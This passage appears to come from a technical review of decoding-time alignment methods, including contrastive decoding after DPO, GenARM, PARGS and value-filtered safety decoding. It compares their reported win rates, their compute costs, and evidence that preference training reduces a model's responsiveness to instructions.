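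Their argument starts from the fact that a DPO model can still prefer a worse answer. Suppose the reference model makes a bad answer 100 times as likely as a good one, the good answer's reward is higher by 0.3, and β is 0.1. Ideal training multiplies the good answer's odds by e³, or about 20, so the bad answer remains five times as likely. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities removes that starting preference, so the ratio favours the good answer. But the starting preference also reflects the model's knowledge of grammar and word order, so the method needs the constraint.

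The table shows how often the method beat greedy decoding from the same DPO model. Where it gives a range, the results come from six preference datasets.

| Model | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, DPO on small added adapters | reward model | 61–98% (average 82%) |
| Llama 3B, DPO on all weights | reward model | 54–89% (average 71%) |
| OLMo-2-7B, released DPO version | GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5% |
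| OLMo-2-13B, released DPO version | GPT-4 Turbo | 75.2% |
| Llama 3B, one dataset | people | 58.7% |

The first row probably overstates the benefit. DPO had changed those models little, because it trained only small adapters on a tenth of the preference data. The new decoding method added less when DPO trained all the weights. The OLMo results are stronger evidence, since other developers had already trained those models on a large set of preferences. However, the judges may have partly been favoring longer answers. In one example, greedy decoding only classifies a thermostat as "Smart Home", while the new method adds a sentence of explanation.

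The human result of 58.7% is less certain. The study collected 502 judgments across four comparisons, so the margin of error is almost 9 points if the judgments were evenly divided. People more clearly preferred the method to sampling two answers and keeping the one a small reward model chose. The method won 73.5% of those comparisons and used about the same amount of computation.

The model being subtracted has to be a suitable earlier version of the model being steered. When Berdoz and colleagues subtracted a smaller, separately trained Llama model from their 8B DPO model, the rewards were far lower, and on one dataset they were about the same as with greedy decoding. When two models differ in many ways, the contrast between them includes unrelated differences, as it does with two badly matched prompts. With models trained with PPO, the average reward rose on two datasets but fell from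 7.2 to 3.0 on a third.

On a single GPU, the method generates text at about half the speed of greedy decoding. The researchers also used its answers as preferred examples for another round of DPO, which would avoid this slowdown. With greedy decoding on UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, the best retrained model beat the original 62% of the time. A further round of training brought the win rate back to 50%.

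### GenARM: a reward for every token

Xu and colleagues train a separate language model as the reward model. An answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under this model, and training makes the sum higher for preferred answers than for rejected ones. During decoding, they add the reward model's log-probabilities, weighted by 1/β, to those of the original model.

One experiment compared GenARM with DPO on requests from a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, using LLaMA-7B for both. GPT-4 judged 300 pairs of answers, with each answer limited to 128 tokens. The table also includes three other methods that guide decoding with a reward model trained on complete answers.

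| Method | Wins against DPO | Losses | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 63.6% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 54.0% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 45.1% | 7.3 |

GenARM did clearly better than the three older methods and about as well as this particular DPO run. Its lead over DPO was about nine answers, which could easily be chance. Some of the improvement may come from sharpening the original model's predictions. The reward model starts as a copy of the original model, and at the tested setting of β = 1, multiplying the original predictions by those of an unchanged copy would halve the temperature.

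A small reward model can also guide a much larger model. In a test on 805 requests, a 7B reward model closed more than 70% of the gap between a 70B model and its DPO version. Running the reward model adds about a tenth to the computation per token, whereas contrasting two contexts with the 70B model would double it.

GenARM can combine separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights that the user changes during decoding. Later methods need fewer models to do this. *PARM* (2025) uses one reward model for several preferences and adjusts its parameters to the chosen weights, and *UniARM* (2026) develops the same idea.

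### Can a reward model judge an unfinished answer?

ARGS scores partial answers with a reward model trained only on complete ones. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a model may assign any reward to a partial answer, because the training loss depends only on complete answers. For example, a reward model that gave zero until the last token and then the correct score would fit the training data perfectly but provide no guidance while the answer was being generated.

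The theorem describes only what can happen. On summaries, ARGS still raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, so its scores for partial answers must have contained some useful information.

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues' method, PARGS, trains on the beginnings of answers and labels each one by whether its full answer won or lost. A good beginning is therefore labeled a loss when a bad ending makes the full answer lose. With enough data, such cases average out, and the score reflects how likely an answer with that beginning is to win. PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36 on the summaries, close to PPO's 2.41.

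With GPT-4 as the judge, PARGS won 59% of its comparisons with DPO on summaries and 65% on UltraFeedback. On dialogue, it won only 27% and lost 59%. The UltraFeedback win is weak evidence, because the DPO model used there earned a lower average reward than it had before DPO training.

PARGS calls its reward model for each of ten candidate tokens. These calls added 47% to the computation per token with a reward model about a twentieth the size of the main model. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that scores the whole vocabulary at once.

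Another solution is to estimate the value of a partial answer, which is the average final reward if the model continues normally from there. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, point out that the usual exponential formula can magnify errors in this estimate. If every estimate is off by at most 0.1 and the strength is 10, up to 46% of the probability could go to the wrong tokens. They instead discard tokens whose estimated chance of leading to a safe answer is below a threshold. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, so errors matter only near the threshold.

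With exact values, there is also a limit on how often the filter interferes with an answer that would have been safe anyway. If 95% of ordinary answers to every prompt are safe, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 5.3% of those safe answers. Learned values don't guarantee this limit, so the method sets the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers.

The partial-answer objection applies differently to context contrast. The PMI of a partial answer is well defined, because the model assigns the partial answer a probability under both contexts. But the PMI measures only what the text so far reveals about the context, so it can't predict whether a promising beginning will lead to wrong physics.

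### Direct comparisons are scarce

Few experiments compare prompt contrast with preference training on the same model and tasks. In the most useful one, by Mu and colleagues, further training helped Llama-3.1-8B more than contrast did, and applying contrast to the trained model added little.

The design limits what we can conclude about human preferences, because people didn't choose between the answers used in training. The model was trained on about 151,000 example conversations, then with DPO on about 30,000 pairs of answers. In a third of the pairs, the preferred answer came from GPT-4o and the rejected one was the worst of three from a weaker model. In the rest, the rejected answer followed a different system prompt or a looser version of the instructions, so much of the DPO data also contrasted two contexts. The result supports training on good examples of the desired behaviour, but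 it doesn't separate the value of outside judgments from that of the contrast or the extra examples.

Mu and colleagues suggest that prompt contrast amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for prioritizing the system prompt. This could explain why contrast added so little after training. If the trained model already acts on the system prompt, the rules it still breaks may be those where the prompt has little effect on its predictions, leaving contrast little to amplify.

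*SFAD* (2026) includes both context-aware decoding and DPO but does not test them as alternatives. On Qwen3-14B, context-aware decoding raised six scores by 0.5 to 2.2 points with twice the computation. The paper applied DPO to a smaller draft model that proposes text for the larger one, so any difference between the two methods' results could also come from the different decoding system.

Results from separate papers, such as Dong and colleagues' persona scores and GenARM's near-tie with DPO, can't be compared directly because the papers used different models, tasks and judges. A proper test would use one model and one set of system prompts, collect people's choices between answers for DPO training, and have other people compare the results without knowing which method produced them.

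### When training uses less computation

We can compare how much computation DPO and context contrast need even without knowing which gives better answers. Rashid and colleagues use the standard estimate that running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass in training takes about 4 more and DPO's reference model another 2, so DPO takes about 8 operations per parameter for each training token. Context contrast adds one run of the model, or 2 operations per parameter, for each generated token.

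Suppose a developer has 50 million tokens of existing answers, such as 100,000 pairs with 250 tokens per answer. For a model with N parameters, one pass of DPO takes

50 million × 8N = 400 million × N operations

The extra run for contrastive decoding takes as much compute as the training after 200 million generated tokens (200 million × 2N), or 400,000 answers of 500 tokens each. Each training token takes as much compute as the extra run for four generated tokens, whatever the model's size.

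Several simplifications affect this figure:

- The calculation leaves out prompts. Long prompts add to the cost of training, and a long contrast context adds to the cost of decoding.
- It assumes one successful training run. Trying five settings would raise the break-even point to a billion generated tokens.
- It assumes that the answers and judgments already exist. Paying people to compare 100,000 pairs could cost far more than the computation.
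- It counts operations instead of time. Training processes many tokens at once, while generation often leaves a GPU waiting for data from memory, so the extra run may cost more than its operation count suggests.
- Training also needs more memory than running the model, which may rule it out on the available hardware.

Alignment-aware decoding requires both the training and the extra run, so it always uses more compute than the DPO model alone. Its answers have to be enough better to justify slowing down every response.

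### Training that makes a model harder to steer

Preference training can also reduce the effect of a context, which would leave less for contrastive decoding to amplify. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (October 2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using everyday decisions where cultural values lead to different but reasonable choices. They trained models towards one end of each of six value scales, such as collectivism to individualism, and then instructed them to answer from either end.

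The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on example answers. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF. Early in the training on examples, the models already chose the favoured side on almost every new question when the prompt named no perspective. With more training, they also became worse at following an instruction to take the other side. Weakening the KL penalty in DPO or RLHF made this decline larger. The decline extended to subjects absent from the training data, and eventually to answers in the models' own words.

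When steering fails, a model might still be able to identify the requested view without expressing it, or it might no longer be able to tell which answer matches. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues showed the models a description of one perspective and asked which of two answers expressed it. The models also failed this test on most of the questions where steering had failed. Training them only on recognition questions restored much of their ability to follow the instructions and mostly preserved their default view.

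These models were trained on deliberately one-sided data, so the size of the effect may be different in commercial chatbots. Preference training also doesn't always have this effect. Mu and colleagues' training made a model follow its system prompt more closely, because the training examples rewarded doing so.

Decoding can restore the lost responsiveness only if the trained model's predictions still differ between the two contexts. Suppose the model gives the collectivist option a probability of 1% by default and 10% when instructed to take the collectivist view. It still chooses the individualist option, but the instruction has a large effect. Any α above about 0.92 would change the choice, and at α = 1 the collectivist option would have a probability of 55%. If the probability is 1% in both cases, the contrast is zero and no α can change the choice.

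The recognition failures suggest that many questions may be closer to the second case. But the test records only which option gets the higher probability, so a model that fails it could still have a weak contrast. Dong and colleagues found with their simulated weak students that contrast can recover behaviour that training has suppressed, at least when the prompt still shifts the predictions. Dierking and colleagues didn't test contrastive decoding on their models, so nobody has shown that it can undo this loss.

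Before generating any steered answers, a developer can check how much of the contrast remains after training by scoring the same answers under two opposing instructions with both the original and the trained model. If most of the contrast is gone and the original model is still available, Liu and colleagues' formula with λ below 1 would move the predictions back towards that model, though it would also weaken whatever else the training taught.
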